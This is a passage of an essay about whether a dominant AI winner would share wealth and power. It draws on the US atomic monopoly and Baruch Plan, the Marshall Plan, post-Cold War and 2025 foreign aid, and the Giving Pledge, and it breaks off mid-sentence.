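As the economy grows, a fixed standard of living costs a shrinking share of it. Growth doesn't make power easier to give up in the same way, because power depends on how much each side has compared with the other. For example, giving up half the votes in a company means losing just as much control over it after the company has grown a thousandfold.

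Suppose one winner owned everything after millionfold economic growth and gave away 0.0001% of it. Other people would live as well as they do now, but the winner would have 999,999 times as much as all of them together. It would have shared benefits but no power, because the others could not outbid it for land, defend themselves against it or make it keep giving.

Alexander calls rule by a few technology owners and coups by AI company executives serious concerns, and says people should fight to prevent them. But he addresses his argument to people who fear being poor. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh likewise distinguish between the right to benefit from a technology and the right to a say in governing it.

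Anthropic's plans show that founders can give away most of their shares and keep their voting power. The founders will together hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters that go to shareholders, through a special share. Sataua reports that each founder needs to keep only 2% of their original stake to help decide how that share votes, so their promise to give away 80% of their shares does not limit this control. A separate trust can appoint most of the board, which does limit what the founders can do with their votes.

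Good intentions can even be a reason to keep power. A winner that plans to do good may worry that others would waste its wealth or use it for harm, and the more it trusts its own judgement, the less it will want to give them a vote. It could feed and house everyone on Earth without giving anyone the power to overrule its decisions.

The low-cost argument also assumes that a richer winner will miss each unit of wealth less. That is true of someone who wants a comfortable life, but not of someone whose goals grow with their resources. Suppose a winner wants to settle as many star systems as it can, and keeping everyone else comfortable uses up the resources of one system. The winner has to give up one system whether it can settle a hundred or a million. If it values other people's comfort less than one star system, it will refuse to share in both cases.

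Few people seem to have goals like that today, but Yudkowsky points out that nobody has ever offered them the universe, so their modest ambitions don't prove much. A founder with $20 billion in shares who gives away 80% still has $4 billion, which can buy almost anything one person could use on Earth. The gift is weaker evidence of what the founder would give up if money could buy star systems.

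## Sharing when nobody can compel it: the American atomic monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The motives described so far lead to different predictions about a leader that nobody can force to share. The nearest thing to a historical test is the American monopoly on the atomic bomb. By the dates in Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?*, the United States was the only country with the bomb from its first test on 16 July 1945 until the Soviet test on 29 August 1949. Although no other state could have forced it to, the United States offered in June 1946 to hand the technology to an international body and eventually to give up its bombs.

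The American lead was smaller than it looked. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), which studies the episode for lessons about AI, puts the American stockpile at about seven bombs at the end of 1946, 13 a year later and 50 in 1948. One war plan from January 1946 called for 196. The Soviet army was also strong enough to overrun much of Europe. The United States was therefore dominant but lacked a decisive strategic advantage, because others could still contest its position. Before it won, it had made no promise to the world, although it had made a private one to Britain.

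### A plan to own the dangerous parts

The offer began in January 1946, when Secretary of State James Byrnes asked his deputy, Dean Acheson, to lead a committee on the control of atomic energy. The committee appointed five consultants under David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company. One of them, the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, had directed the laboratory that built the bomb. He taught the others the science and drafted much of their proposal, which became known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

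In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) proposed that only an international Atomic Development Authority should run uranium mines and reactors. The consultants reasoned that if countries kept their own and promised to use them peacefully, inspectors would have to detect secret misuse inside legal plants. Under the proposal, a uranium mine run by anyone else would itself be a warning sign, whatever its owner claimed to be doing there.

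The Authority would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium deposits, refine the ore, and run the plants that made material for bombs. It alone could do research on atomic explosives, because it had to know more than any government that might try to cheat. Countries and companies could get licences for safer work, such as running research reactors, making medical isotopes and eventually generating power. The Authority would lease them "denatured" fuel, which contained an extra isotope meant to make it useless in a bomb. Other scientists soon doubted that denaturing would work, and they turned out to be right.

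The Authority would also spread its plants and stockpiles around the world. A government could still seize the ones on its soil, but other countries would see it happen and would have plants of their own to fall back on. This would have shared power as well as benefits, because the United States could not easily have taken back a plant in the Soviet Union.

It would not have happened quickly. The United States would release its knowledge in roughly four steps:

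1. While the United Nations discussed the plan, other governments would receive enough theory to judge it. Acheson's committee thought this might save a capable rival up to one year out of five.
2. Once governments had set up the Authority, it would receive most of the remaining science.
3. When it was ready to run industrial plants, it would receive the practical know-how.
4. It would learn how to build a bomb only when it took over research on explosives.

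Physical control would pass to the Authority in a similar order, from raw materials to factories to explosives. The United States would have to stop making bombs at some stage, but Acheson's committee left the date to the American government. The existing factories would stay on American soil throughout the transition. Barnard and colleagues pointed out that if the plan broke down, the country would still be "in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons."

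### Baruch's version

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission. Baruch did not want to just present other people's ideas. In his speech of 14 June 1946, which Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) reproduces, he kept the Authority but changed several other parts of the proposal, such as leaving more of the mining and refining to private industry.

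Baruch's largest change concerned punishment, which the consultants had deliberately not discussed. He wanted the treaty to fix penalties in advance for offences such as possessing a bomb illegally or seizing one of the Authority's plants. Under the UN Charter, any of the five permanent members of the Security Council could veto action against itself. Baruch insisted that no country should have a veto over these penalties. He argued that a government that seized a plant might have a bomb within a year, which left no time for debate.

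Several of Baruch's own colleagues thought the dispute over the veto mattered very little, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war with it whether or not the Security Council had voted. But Baruch had told the American public that removing the veto for treaty violations was essential, which left him little room to compromise.

The order of the stages mattered more. One of the Authority's first jobs would be to survey the world's uranium and thorium, including the Soviet Union's. The United States would stop making bombs only after governments had agreed on a control system, put it into operation and set punishments for violations. It would then dispose of its bombs under the treaty and give the Authority everything it knew about making them. Carnegie Endowment (2005) describes the last step as a guarantee to eliminate the entire stockpile once the Authority could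 ensure that no other state was able to build a bomb. Baruch named no date, and he made the offer subject to American constitutional processes, so the Senate could still have refused.

Zaidi and Dafoe call this order a "hidden U.S. veto". The Soviet Union would have revealed its mines and its progress while the United States had given up very little, and the United States could then have withdrawn. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, made the same complaint. He compared the negotiation to a card game in which the Soviet Union held only two cards, American ignorance of its research and of its uranium, and Baruch was asking to see both before deciding whether to keep playing.

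But under the reverse order, the United States would have destroyed its bombs before it could find out whether the Soviet Union had a secret programme, and the Soviet Union did have one.

### The Soviet answer

Moscow proposed the reverse order. Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko called for a treaty that would ban atomic weapons and require all existing ones to be destroyed within three months of its taking effect. Measures to check compliance would come later.

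| | Acheson–Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Soviet proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the dangerous plants | The Authority | The Authority, with more mining and refining in private hands | Each country |
| Who checks compliance | The Authority | The Authority | A committee under the Security Council |
| Who punishes violations | Left open | The treaty powers, with no veto | Each country, under its own laws |
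| When the United States gives up its bombs | At a late stage, with no date | Once controls are working, with no date | Within three months |

Neither government moved far. In October the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, denounced the Baruch Plan as a way to preserve the American monopoly. In November Stalin approved a call for permanent international inspection, but wanted to keep inspections under the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, a Soviet diplomat privately told one of Baruch's aides that the Soviet Union wanted to pursue its own policies without outside control.

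On 31 December 1946, ten of the commission's twelve members voted for a report that contained Baruch's proposals. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan was not adopted, because the Soviet Union could still veto it in the Security Council.

A more generous offer would probably have failed too. In August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, Stalin had launched a crash programme to build a bomb. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's files, reports that Gromyko said forty years later he was certain Stalin would never have given up the programme. Zaidi and Dafoe think an agreement would have required very different circumstances, such as Stalin's death in 1945 or a Soviet Union content to be a junior power.

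The Soviet test in 1949 surprised nearly everyone, including people who had predicted its timing fairly well. By then the United States had more than a hundred bombs. It had kept making them throughout the negotiations, and because the Soviet Union had refused, American leaders never had to decide whether to carry out the final stage.

### Why Washington made the offer

The people behind the offer wanted different things. Some feared the monopoly would be short. In September 1944 the government's two leading science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, told the secretary of war that other countries could catch up within four years. They recommended sharing scientific information with every country under international inspection. The consultants of 1946 also wrote that the monopoly could not last, and expected the situation to change profoundly within five to twenty years.

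General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, usually said that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb. He was secretly trying to buy up the world's uranium and believed he had nearly succeeded. His estimate persuaded Truman, and secrecy rules kept scientists who disagreed from properly challenging Groves. Groves sat on Acheson's committee and signed the letter that recommended the consultants' report, but in January 1946 he had told Congress that without an enforceable ban, the United States and its dependable allies must have "exclusive supremacy in the field."

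Zaidi and Dafoe report that most officials looked no more than about a decade ahead, which is why the expected length of the monopoly mattered so much. An official who expected it to last four years could see an arms race coming within the decade and had reason to prefer a ban, while for one who expected twenty years, the arms race was too far off to affect the decision.

This fits the argument that sharing is a form of insurance. The people most worried about losing the lead were generally the most eager to trade it away, while those who felt safe were lukewarm or opposed. Byrnes accepted a cooperative approach for a related reason. He had hoped the bomb would make the Soviet Union more flexible in negotiations, but found that it did not.

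Moral concern also played a part, mostly among people with little power over the final decision. Many of the scientists who built the bomb campaigned for international control, and Oppenheimer put their ideas into the consultants' report. But when he told Truman he felt he had blood on his hands, Truman dismissed him as a "cry-baby scientist" and kept him away from policy.

The motives of Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, are harder to judge. In July 1945 he wanted the Soviet Union to liberalise before the United States would cooperate on the bomb. By September he was urging a pact in which the West would share the peaceful uses of atomic energy and promise not to use the bomb, if the Soviet Union agreed not to develop one. He had become more worried about the weapon and less hopeful of changing the Soviet system. He was also about to retire, and Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that this let him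 leave a legacy at little personal risk.

Public opinion created pressure both for and against international cooperation. In September 1945 about 70% of Americans did not want to share the secret of the bomb, although 90% thought other countries would soon have it anyway. A month later, 67% wanted the major powers to agree never to use the bomb. Politicians could satisfy much of this opinion by negotiating, whether or not they reached a deal. Domestic pressure led Truman to commit to international control in late 1945, before Byrnes had tried to get anything in return.

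In February 1946, newspapers revealed that Soviet spies had sought atomic secrets, and support for sharing fell. According to a summary from the Rising Powers Initiative, the historians Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko argue that Truman was at first willing to consider cooperation but discovered that it would be political suicide. Voters who can press a winner to share its gains at home may punish it for sharing them abroad, especially with a rival.

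The least generous motive was to lock in an advantage. Baruch and his team believed their plan went as far as the country safely could. If Moscow refused, they were content for the United States to remain the dominant atomic power for decades. The historian Shane Maddock goes further and argues that Baruch designed the plan as an obvious propaganda ploy. Nic Lewis, a historian at the Los Alamos laboratory, says in *The Race to Nonproliferation* that Truman "wasn't really on board" with giving up the stockpile and sharing secrets with the Soviet Union (Summerscales, 2026). By contrast, the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *The Baruch Plan* in 1972 called the plan "an early, serious attempt" at international control.

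The terms of the offer don't settle whether it was sincere. Both a sincere government that feared cheating and a cynical one that expected Moscow to refuse would have wanted inspections before disarming. The American government's conduct during the talks is slightly better evidence. It made no concessions on the plan's main terms in six months, and Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by the middle of 1946 it was negotiating for propaganda purposes, as was the Soviet Union.

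This evidence suggests that a winner can have reasons to share. Serious people inside the American government proposed giving up the most powerful weapon in the world, and for a few months their proposal was close to official policy. But the motives behind the report were weaker in the people who turned it into an offer. They attached conditions under which the United States would give up its lead last, and only after every other country had lost the means to catch up.

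### The promise to Britain

Britain was the one country that did hold a promise. It had started the first serious bomb programme, then moved its experts into the American one and became a junior partner. At Quebec in August 1943, President Roosevelt and Winston Churchill agreed that neither country would use the bomb against the other, and that neither would use it against anyone else or pass information to third parties without the other's consent. Britain let the president set whatever terms he considered fair for its share of any commercial benefits.

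Roosevelt and Churchill made a second, more generous agreement at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park in September 1944. Under it, full collaboration for military and commercial purposes would continue after Japan's defeat unless both governments agreed to end it. These agreements were close to an ex ante pledge, because nobody had yet built a bomb, although both sides already knew that the factories would be in America.

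Roosevelt died in April 1945. He and Churchill had kept their agreement secret from most policymakers, including Truman, who ignored it when he found out. In November Truman signed a short memorandum with the British and Canadian prime ministers in favour of "full and effective cooperation", and little came of that either. In August 1946, less than two months after Baruch offered to share atomic knowledge with the whole world in stages, Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act. The Act made it a crime to pass secret atomic information to other countries, including Britain, the closest American ally. It barred even exchanges about industrial uses until Congress was satisfied that effective international safeguards existed.

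The pledge had weaknesses that a better one could avoid. It was secret, so most of the legislators who passed the Act did not know they were breaking it. It was a personal agreement between two leaders, not a Senate-approved treaty, and within a year of Hyde Park neither was in office. Britain also had no way to enforce it.

Britain did have some say over uranium supplies that the Americans wanted. This helped it obtain a limited exchange of information in 1948, but it gave up its right to be consulted before the United States used the bomb. Meanwhile, Britain had restarted its own programme, and it tested a bomb in October 1952. The United States resumed close cooperation on weapons in 1958, after Britain had also tested a hydrogen bomb and could manage without American help. This restored much of what Roosevelt had promised.

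### Sharing after the monopoly

American sharing with the rest of the world followed a similar course. In December 1953, four years after the Soviet test, President Eisenhower proposed *Atoms for Peace*, under which the United States would help other countries with civilian nuclear technology if they promised not to build weapons. His proposal led in 1957 to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. Unlike the Authority Baruch proposed, the IAEA does not own the world's mines and reactors. By then, owning the mines was no longer practical, because uranium had turned out to be fairly common.

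The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 turned this exchange into a general bargain. Countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them, and in return gained access to peaceful nuclear technology. The five states that had already tested weapons promised to negotiate towards disarmament but kept their weapons, so they shared the benefits of nuclear technology while giving up very little power.

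Peaceful nuclear help had mixed results. Summerscales notes that France, India and Pakistan received it and later built weapons, though India and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But about 40 countries can build nuclear weapons, and only nine have done so. In *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary working paper, Stafford and Trager (2022) credit civilian assistance with helping to persuade countries such as Egypt and Ukraine to forgo nuclear weapons, though they accept that American and Soviet protection of allies also mattered.

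The United States shared more after it lost its monopoly partly because it had less to protect. Secrets that the Soviet Union and Britain already knew were worth less to it, and offering reactors to other countries could win it friends. Stafford and Trager suggest another reason, using a model of two rivals racing towards a powerful technology. The leader can offer the laggard either money or knowledge to stop racing.

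Paying a laggard to stop racing works badly. It could take a lump sum and keep racing, and it would refuse instalments because the leader could stop paying once it was far enough ahead. Suppose instead that the laggard stops racing when it is two years behind, and the leader gives it each new discovery after a two-year delay. After ten years the laggard is still only two years behind, so it can credibly threaten to start racing again if the leader stops sharing. If it had accepted money and stopped its research, it would be twelve years behind and the threat would not be credible.

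In the model, when the prize for winning is large, a bargain is possible only if the gap between the rivals is neither too small nor too large. A laggard that is only slightly behind may prefer to race, and one that is far behind can't make the leader share. In 1946 many Americans thought the gap was about twenty years, which would have meant they had little to fear if the Soviets refused a bargain. In fact, Stalin intended to race, and his scientists were three years from a test.

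The model is about rivals, but the treaty mostly rewarded countries that were not competing for the lead. The leader rewarded them to keep the number of nuclear powers small, a motive it had only because they could have built their own weapons.

### How far the case fits AI

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a bargain of this kind for AI. Only countries that regulated their most advanced AI development, and let an international agency check that they did, could import the best AI chips. The agency would also promote research and the sharing of benefits. Chips are easier to control than uranium in that many steps in their production involve only one to three companies, whereas each sensitive good in the nuclear trade has 6 to 59 manufacturers. But a country that could build strong AI with few chips, or make its own, would have less reason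 to accept the bargain.

The atomic case is limited evidence about how an AI winner that made no sharing pledge would behave. It is a single episode, as Zaidi and Dafoe stress, and it came straight after a world war in which the bombing of two cities had shown everyone what the technology could do. The American government also owned the whole project, whereas an AI lead is more likely to belong to a company. A company might want to sell what a government would rather keep secret, and its own government could forbid it to share.

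Atomic energy had also created little wealth to share by 1946. The United States had destroyed two cities with atomic bombs and held a small stockpile, but cheap atomic electricity was still only a prediction. AI already earns money across the economy, so a winner could share the proceeds, or access to its systems, without telling anyone how to build them. Baruch had no such option, because the plants that might one day supply electricity also made material for bombs. His failure is therefore better evidence about whether an AI winner would share power than about whether it would share income.

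Another difference makes power sharing look harder for AI. Once a country can destroy its enemy even after being attacked, more nuclear weapons add little to its security, so the United States could eventually tolerate a Soviet arsenal. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which further advances in AI would stop being useful, so a leader might never feel safe letting others catch up.

The atomic monopoly was also temporary, and the strongest support for giving it up came from people who knew that. An AI leader that expected its lead to be permanent would lack their main reason to share. If it expected this only because an adviser as confident as Groves said so, it might share nothing and learn four years later that its lead was temporary.

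## Giving with and without a rival: the Marshall Plan

The United States kept the bomb, but between 1948 and 1952 it sent about $13 billion to sixteen countries through the European Recovery Program, or Marshall Plan, and asked for less than a tenth of it back. It had made no such promise during the war, so its motives for giving arose after victory. But by 1948 it had a rival in the Soviet Union, and an AI winner might not have one. The United States also gave aid before it much feared the Soviet Union and again after the Soviet Union collapsed, and those years are a better guide to what a winner gives when nobody threatens it.

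### What the plan cost

Secretary of State George Marshall proposed the plan in June 1947, a year after Baruch presented his. The Congressional Research Service's *The Marshall Plan* (2018), a history written for Congress, puts the total at $13.3 billion, or about $143 billion in 2017 dollars. That was about 5% of American output in 1948, or a little over 1% a year when spread over four years. The Banque de France estimates that the total was nearly 10.5% of one year's output for the recipients.

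Britain received the most, about a quarter of the money that went to individual countries, and France received about a fifth. More than a quarter of the total went to West Germany, Italy and Austria, which had recently been on the other side in the war.

Grants made up over 90% of the aid. The Americans preferred them because Europe was short of dollars, and repaying loans would have made the shortage worse. Most of the money bought American food, fuel, raw materials and machinery. Each government had to set aside an equal sum in its own currency and needed American approval to spend it on projects such as power stations and housing.

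The Marshall Plan shared benefits but very little power. The recipients met each year to recommend how to divide the aid, but the American administrators could withhold it, as they threatened to do in Italy and did in Greece in April 1950. Congress also approved the money one year at a time, so the United States could have stopped at any point.

### Before the Soviet threat

During the war, the United States had supplied its allies through the Lend-Lease programme without asking for immediate payment. Truman ended it in August 1945, within days of Japan's surrender. Congress had already barred its use for reconstruction, so he had little legal authority to continue it. Britain, which had turned its economy over to the war and relied on American supplies, suddenly had to pay for them.

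The economist John Maynard Keynes went to Washington to ask for a gift or an interest-free loan for Britain. He got a loan of $3.75 billion at 2% interest, repayable over fifty years from 1951. In return, Britain had to let foreigners exchange the pounds they earned for dollars. It began doing this in July 1947 and lost dollars so fast that it stopped after five weeks. Washington was more generous about wartime supplies, writing off some $20 billion of them and charging Britain $650 million for what remained.

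The United States also paid over 70% of the costs of the United Nations Relief and Rehabilitation Administration, which sent food, medicine and machinery to ruined countries, including Poland and Yugoslavia, which had new communist governments. In 1943 the agency's members agreed that those that had not been invaded would each contribute about 1% of a year's national income, and in 1945 they agreed to contribute again. The United States then declined to keep the agency going, partly because many in Congress disliked feeding communist countries. Suspicion of the Soviet Union, which helped to end this aid, later inspired the Marshall Plan.

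The United States provided Europe with about $11 billion in the two and a half years before the Marshall Plan, roughly two-thirds of it as loans. The yearly figures below are calculated from the Congressional Research Service's totals.

| | July 1945 to December 1947 | Marshall Plan |
|---|---|---|
| Total aid | about $11 billion in 2½ years | about $13 billion in 3½ years |
| Aid per year | $4.4 billion | $3.7 billion |
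| Share given as grants or relief | about a third | over 90% |
| Gifts per year | about $1.5 billion | about $3.4 billion |

The United States provided money slightly faster before the Marshall Plan than during it. The main change under the plan was that most of the money no longer had to be repaid, which more than doubled the gifts.

More than the fear of communism had changed by 1947. Europe was running out of dollars, and the earlier loans and relief had done little for its recovery, so officials had reason to try something else. The fear was also already there in 1946, when supporters of the British loan told Congress that refusing it would push Western Europe towards communism. But even before the Marshall Plan, American gifts came to around 0.6% of the country's output a year.

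### Why Congress paid

The British loan passed by 46 votes to 34 in the Senate and 219 to 155 in the House. Two years later, the Marshall Plan passed by 69 to 17 and 329 to 74. Support rose from under 60% of those voting to about 80%, even though the new programme was much larger and was mostly gifts.

In 1947 this result looked unlikely. Voters wanted tax cuts, Truman was a Democrat facing a Republican Congress, and an election was due the following year. One opponent called the plan "money down a rat hole", and critics calculated it would cost every American $129. In early autumn only half of Americans had heard of the plan, and many of those opposed it.

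The administration responded with a huge campaign. Cabinet members toured the country, and Henry Stimson, who had urged a pact with the Soviet Union on atomic energy, helped lead a citizens' committee of more than 300 prominent people. By December, two-thirds of Americans had heard of the plan and only 17% opposed it.

The campaigners argued that the plan would relieve suffering, open markets for American goods, encourage a united Europe and save money on defence. They also cited the communist threat, which the administration found the most compelling argument, according to the Congressional Research Service. In February 1948 communists seized power in Czechoslovakia, and both houses voted for the plan the next month.

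Business interests helped too. A committee full of industrialists, led by the commerce secretary, Averell Harriman, concluded that the plan would be good for American companies. *Buying Influence*, a paper on the politics of foreign aid, argues that companies in donor countries capture a substantial share of aid, but that governments would give less if those companies didn't benefit. An AI winner that could buy or make everything it wanted might have no exporters lobbying it to give.

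Historians disagree about which motive mattered most. Benn Steil's 2018 history treats the plan mainly as a move in the emerging Cold War. Michael Hogan's 1987 account gives more weight to an older ambition to rebuild Western Europe as a single market on the model of the American New Deal, with business, labour and government working together. If Hogan is right, some of the plan's supporters would have wanted something like it even without Stalin, though they would still have needed votes in Congress.

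In a 1984 study, Alan Milward questioned how badly Europe needed the aid. He argued that its economies were already recovering, and that the crisis of 1947 was a shortage of dollars caused by rapid investment. Industrial output had regained its prewar level in most of the countries that took part, though not in France, Italy or West Germany. Milward's argument weakens the idea that the United States was only responding to an emergency.

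J. Bradford De Long and Barry Eichengreen argued in 1991 that Marshall Plan aid was too small to speed up the recovery much by paying for investment, and that the plan mattered mainly because its conditions pushed governments towards freer markets and sounder budgets. Other economists think the aid relieved important shortages, such as those of raw materials for West German factories. The survey *The Marshall Plan, 1948-1951* notes that most of these effects were probably temporary. On De Long and Eichengreen's view, the United States gained influence over how Europe ran its economy, which gave it a largely self-interested reason to pay.

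The way the money was distributed fits mixed motives. Fear of communism did most to persuade Congress to pay, but economic need had more influence than fear on how the recipients divided the money. Britain received the largest share even though its Communist Party was tiny.

American aid changed as American fears changed. North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, and by September the Americans were telling the Europeans that a growing part of the aid would go to rearmament. They suspended aid to Britain that December, eighteen months before the plan was due to end.

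### After the Soviet Union collapsed

In the 1990s the United States had the chance to do something similar for its former enemies. Central Europe and the former Soviet Union needed new industries, currencies and laws, and the Congressional Research Service's *The Marshall Plan* (1997) described them as perhaps the closest match to Western Europe in 1947. A programme equal to the original would have cost $88 billion in 1990s dollars.

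The United States gave far less. By 2007, fifteen years after the Soviet collapse, it had provided about $28 billion to twelve former Soviet states and several billion more to countries such as Poland and Hungary. The $88 billion figure adjusts only for inflation. To match the Marshall Plan as a share of output, the United States would have had to give more than $88 billion every year.

Some of the money the United States did give was a response to danger. Under a programme named after the senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, it paid to dismantle Soviet nuclear weapons and secure the material inside them. Russia was no longer much of a rival, but its weapons could still harm Americans.

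American aid worldwide fell from about 0.2% of national income in 1990 to about 0.1% in 1997. Other donors also cut their aid. Before the present decade, the years after the Cold War were the only time on record that total aid fell for three years in a row, according to *ODA projections for 2026 and the near‑term* (2026) from the OECD, the organisation of mostly rich countries that keeps the aid statistics.

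Aid given for strategic reasons could end suddenly, as it did in Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Its dictator, Mobutu Sese Seko, had supported anticommunist forces in Africa. Aid from OECD members fell from $1.1 billion in 1988 to $152 million in 1992. Mobutu's corruption and resistance to democratic reform gave donors other reasons to leave, but he had been corrupt all the years they gave aid.

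Western Europe behaved differently. West Germany spent about 4% of its output each year on the former East Germany, whose people had become German voters. In 2004, more than a decade after the Soviet Union collapsed, the European Union admitted eight formerly communist countries. It shared power with them as well as money by giving them votes in its institutions. The existing members acted in their own interest too, as they wanted stable neighbours and larger markets, and none of them was a dominant winner. But their behaviour still counts against the idea that only a powerful enemy can make rich countries share power.

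The contrast between American aid in 1948 and in the 1990s has other explanations too. The ex-communist countries had to build market economies almost from nothing, so money might have done less good there than in Western Europe. Americans had also fought alongside many of the people the Marshall Plan helped. By the 1990s the US government was worried about its budget deficit, and after 1995 Republicans who were sceptical of foreign aid controlled Congress.

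### What research on donors has found

Economists have tried to separate these explanations with data from many countries. *Who gives foreign aid to whom and why?* (Alesina and Dollar, 2000) found that politics and strategy affected how donors divided their aid as much as the recipients' needs and policies did. Former colonies, political allies and countries that voted with the donor at the United Nations received more aid. Countries that became more democratic also received somewhat more.

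This explains who received the money, but not why donors gave as much as they did. Boschini and Olofsgård (2001) studied the second question in *Foreign Aid*, using data on 17 donors from 1970 to 1997. They used military spending by the Soviet Union and its allies, and after 1990 by Russia alone, as their measure of the threat donors faced.

A threat could affect aid in two ways. Donors might give more to keep poorer countries loyal, or they might give less because they needed the money for weapons. The end of the Cold War could therefore have increased aid, by freeing money from defence budgets. Boschini and Olofsgård estimated which effect was stronger with an equation that, in simplified form, is

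ln(aid this year) = a × ln(aid last year) + b × ln(threat) + other factors.

The other factors include each donor's income, budget balance and unemployment, and a measure of disappointment with past aid projects. In the fullest version, a was about 0.56 and b about 0.63 up to 1989. A 10% rise in Eastern military spending came with about 6% more aid in the same year. Because each year's aid also depends on the last, a permanent 10% rise would eventually have raised aid by about 14%. In the 1990s b was close to zero, so aid no longer followed Russian military spending.

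The result is suggestive but not conclusive. All 17 donors faced the same measured threat, so anything else that rose and fell with Soviet military spending could have produced the pattern. When Boschini and Olofsgård allowed for shocks that hit all the donors in the same year, the evidence weakened but didn't disappear.

The effect also varied a great deal among donors. It was especially strong for the United States. But Boschini and Olofsgård found no clear effect among the eight countries that gave the most relative to their economies, or among Canada, Denmark, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden, which have a reputation for giving with fewer strategic motives. These groups are small, so the analysis could have missed a modest effect.

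Losing a rival may make aid smaller but better targeted at need. In the 1990s, total aid began to rise when life expectancy in poor countries was lower, and countries that had mattered strategically in the Cold War received less. The pattern across individual donors was mixed. If an AI winner had no rival to fear, a poor country with no strategic value might therefore lose less than a former ally would.

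Other research gives security a smaller role. Fleck and Kilby (2005), in *How Do Political Changes Influence U.S. Bilateral Aid Allocations?*, examined American aid to 119 countries from 1960 to 1997. They found stronger evidence that development and trade influenced which countries received aid than that strategic importance did. The balance among these factors depended on who controlled the presidency and Congress.

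American aid rose again when the United States faced a new enemy. Fleck and Kilby (2010), in *Changing aid regimes?*, found that aid increased during the War on Terror, even to the poorest countries. But among the main recipients, need began to have less influence on how much aid a country received, after 35 years of growing influence.

### The cuts of 2025

In 2025 the United States cut its foreign aid by 56.9% after inflation, the largest reduction any donor has made in a year. According to the OECD's *Preliminary official development assistance levels in 2025* (2026), the cut accounted for three-quarters of the 23.1% fall in aid from all the donors it tracks. Those donors gave $174.3 billion, or 0.26% of national income, down from 0.34% the year before. Germany became the largest donor for the first time, just ahead of the United States at $29.0 billion.

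A new president had taken office in January and dismantled the US Agency for International Development, which had run most American aid programmes. The German broadcaster DW reported that the United States became the least generous of 34 donors relative to the size of its economy. Its payments to the UN system fell by 87%. Many of the people who lost help, such as patients at clinics in Kenya, could not vote against the decision or punish the government for it.

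In June the OECD projected that aid would fall by another 6.9% in 2026, to its lowest level since 2014, with the steepest cuts in sub-Saharan Africa and the poorest countries. *Aid is shrinking* (Otterstedt and De Fraia, 2026) still cited that projection in late November, and the final figures for 2025 were due in December.

The United States still had rivals when it made these cuts. It was competing with China, including in AI, and Russia was at war with Ukraine. Having a rival therefore does not guarantee that a government will give, because it must also believe that gifts are a good way to compete.

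European governments faced the same problem as the donors in Boschini and Olofsgård's model, and some put military spending ahead of aid. Britain cut its aid budget to spend more on defence. *Global aid gap widens as major donors prioritize higher military spending* (2026), from SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that tracks arms spending, describes major donors in general making the same choice.

Ukraine was the exception, because helping it was a form of defence. American development aid to Ukraine fell by 91%, but 23 other donors increased theirs. Including money from the European Union's institutions, Ukraine received $44.9 billion, the most any country has received in a year and more than the $29.2 billion for all of sub-Saharan Africa. More than $20 billion of Ukraine's total came as loans backed by income from frozen Russian assets rather than as gifts.

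Not every donor followed the American example. Denmark, Norway and Sweden, three of the five countries with a reputation for less strategic giving, increased their aid in 2025. The other two, Canada and the Netherlands, cut theirs by less than 5%. But Belgium and France, also among the more generous donors in Boschini and Olofsgård's data, cut theirs by 21% and 11%.

### What a winner with no rival might give

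The United States kept giving even when it faced no Soviet threat, so a winner with no rival might still give something. The value of its giving would depend on how rich it became. In Scott Alexander's example of 100-fold growth, a winner that controlled nearly the whole economy could keep everyone at today's average income by giving at the Marshall Plan's rate. At the American rate in 2025, roughly 0.1%, it could provide a tenth of that. Even this smaller sum, if spent on the poorest tenth of humanity, would be more than ten times the cost of giving each of them $3 a day.

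But the share of income that Americans give abroad has fallen by about nine-tenths since the Marshall Plan, even though they are more than four times as rich per person as they were in 1950. In 2025 the United States gave the whole world less, after inflation, than it gave sixteen European countries in an average year of the plan. Nothing in this record suggests that a country gives away a fixed share of its income.

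Several motives behind the plan would also be weaker for an AI winner without a rival. A self-sufficient winner would have little use for foreign customers, and one that expected never to decline would not need the lasting order that Ikenberry describes. Americans had just fought in the war that ruined Europe, but AI might make people poor without any such shared experience.

The United States in the 1990s was not a complete winner, either. Russia could still destroy it with nuclear weapons, and the United States needed other countries for trade and military bases. Even so, it gave the former communist states a small fraction of what it had given Western Europe. If a winner with a decisive strategic advantage gave, it would be mostly because it wanted to.

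The countries most likely to want to share their gains are probably those that gave aid steadily with or without a Soviet threat. Norway gave 1.03% of its national income in 2025, close to the Marshall Plan's share of American output, though it had no prospect of dominating other countries. None of these steady donors has ever been the world's leading power, so nobody knows whether they would keep giving after winning.

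## Whether generous intentions last

Nobody has seen how a generous country behaves after winning, but there is a record of what people do after promising to be generous and then getting much richer. Most of the promises by Anthropic's founders and other AI leaders are too recent to test, but Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett started the Giving Pledge in 2010, so its first signers have had sixteen years to give away the half of their wealth that they promised.

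### The signers of 2010

In *The Giving Pledge at 15*, Collins, DeVaan and colleagues (2025) reviewed the pledge's record for the Institute for Policy Studies, a progressive American think tank. In 2010, the pledge's first year, 57 American individuals, couples and families signed. By 2025, 32 were still alive and still billionaires, and their combined wealth had grown by 283%, or 166% after inflation. Only one living couple from the 2010 group, Laura and John Arnold, had given away half of their wealth.

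The 32 had given an average of 17.8%, by the formula

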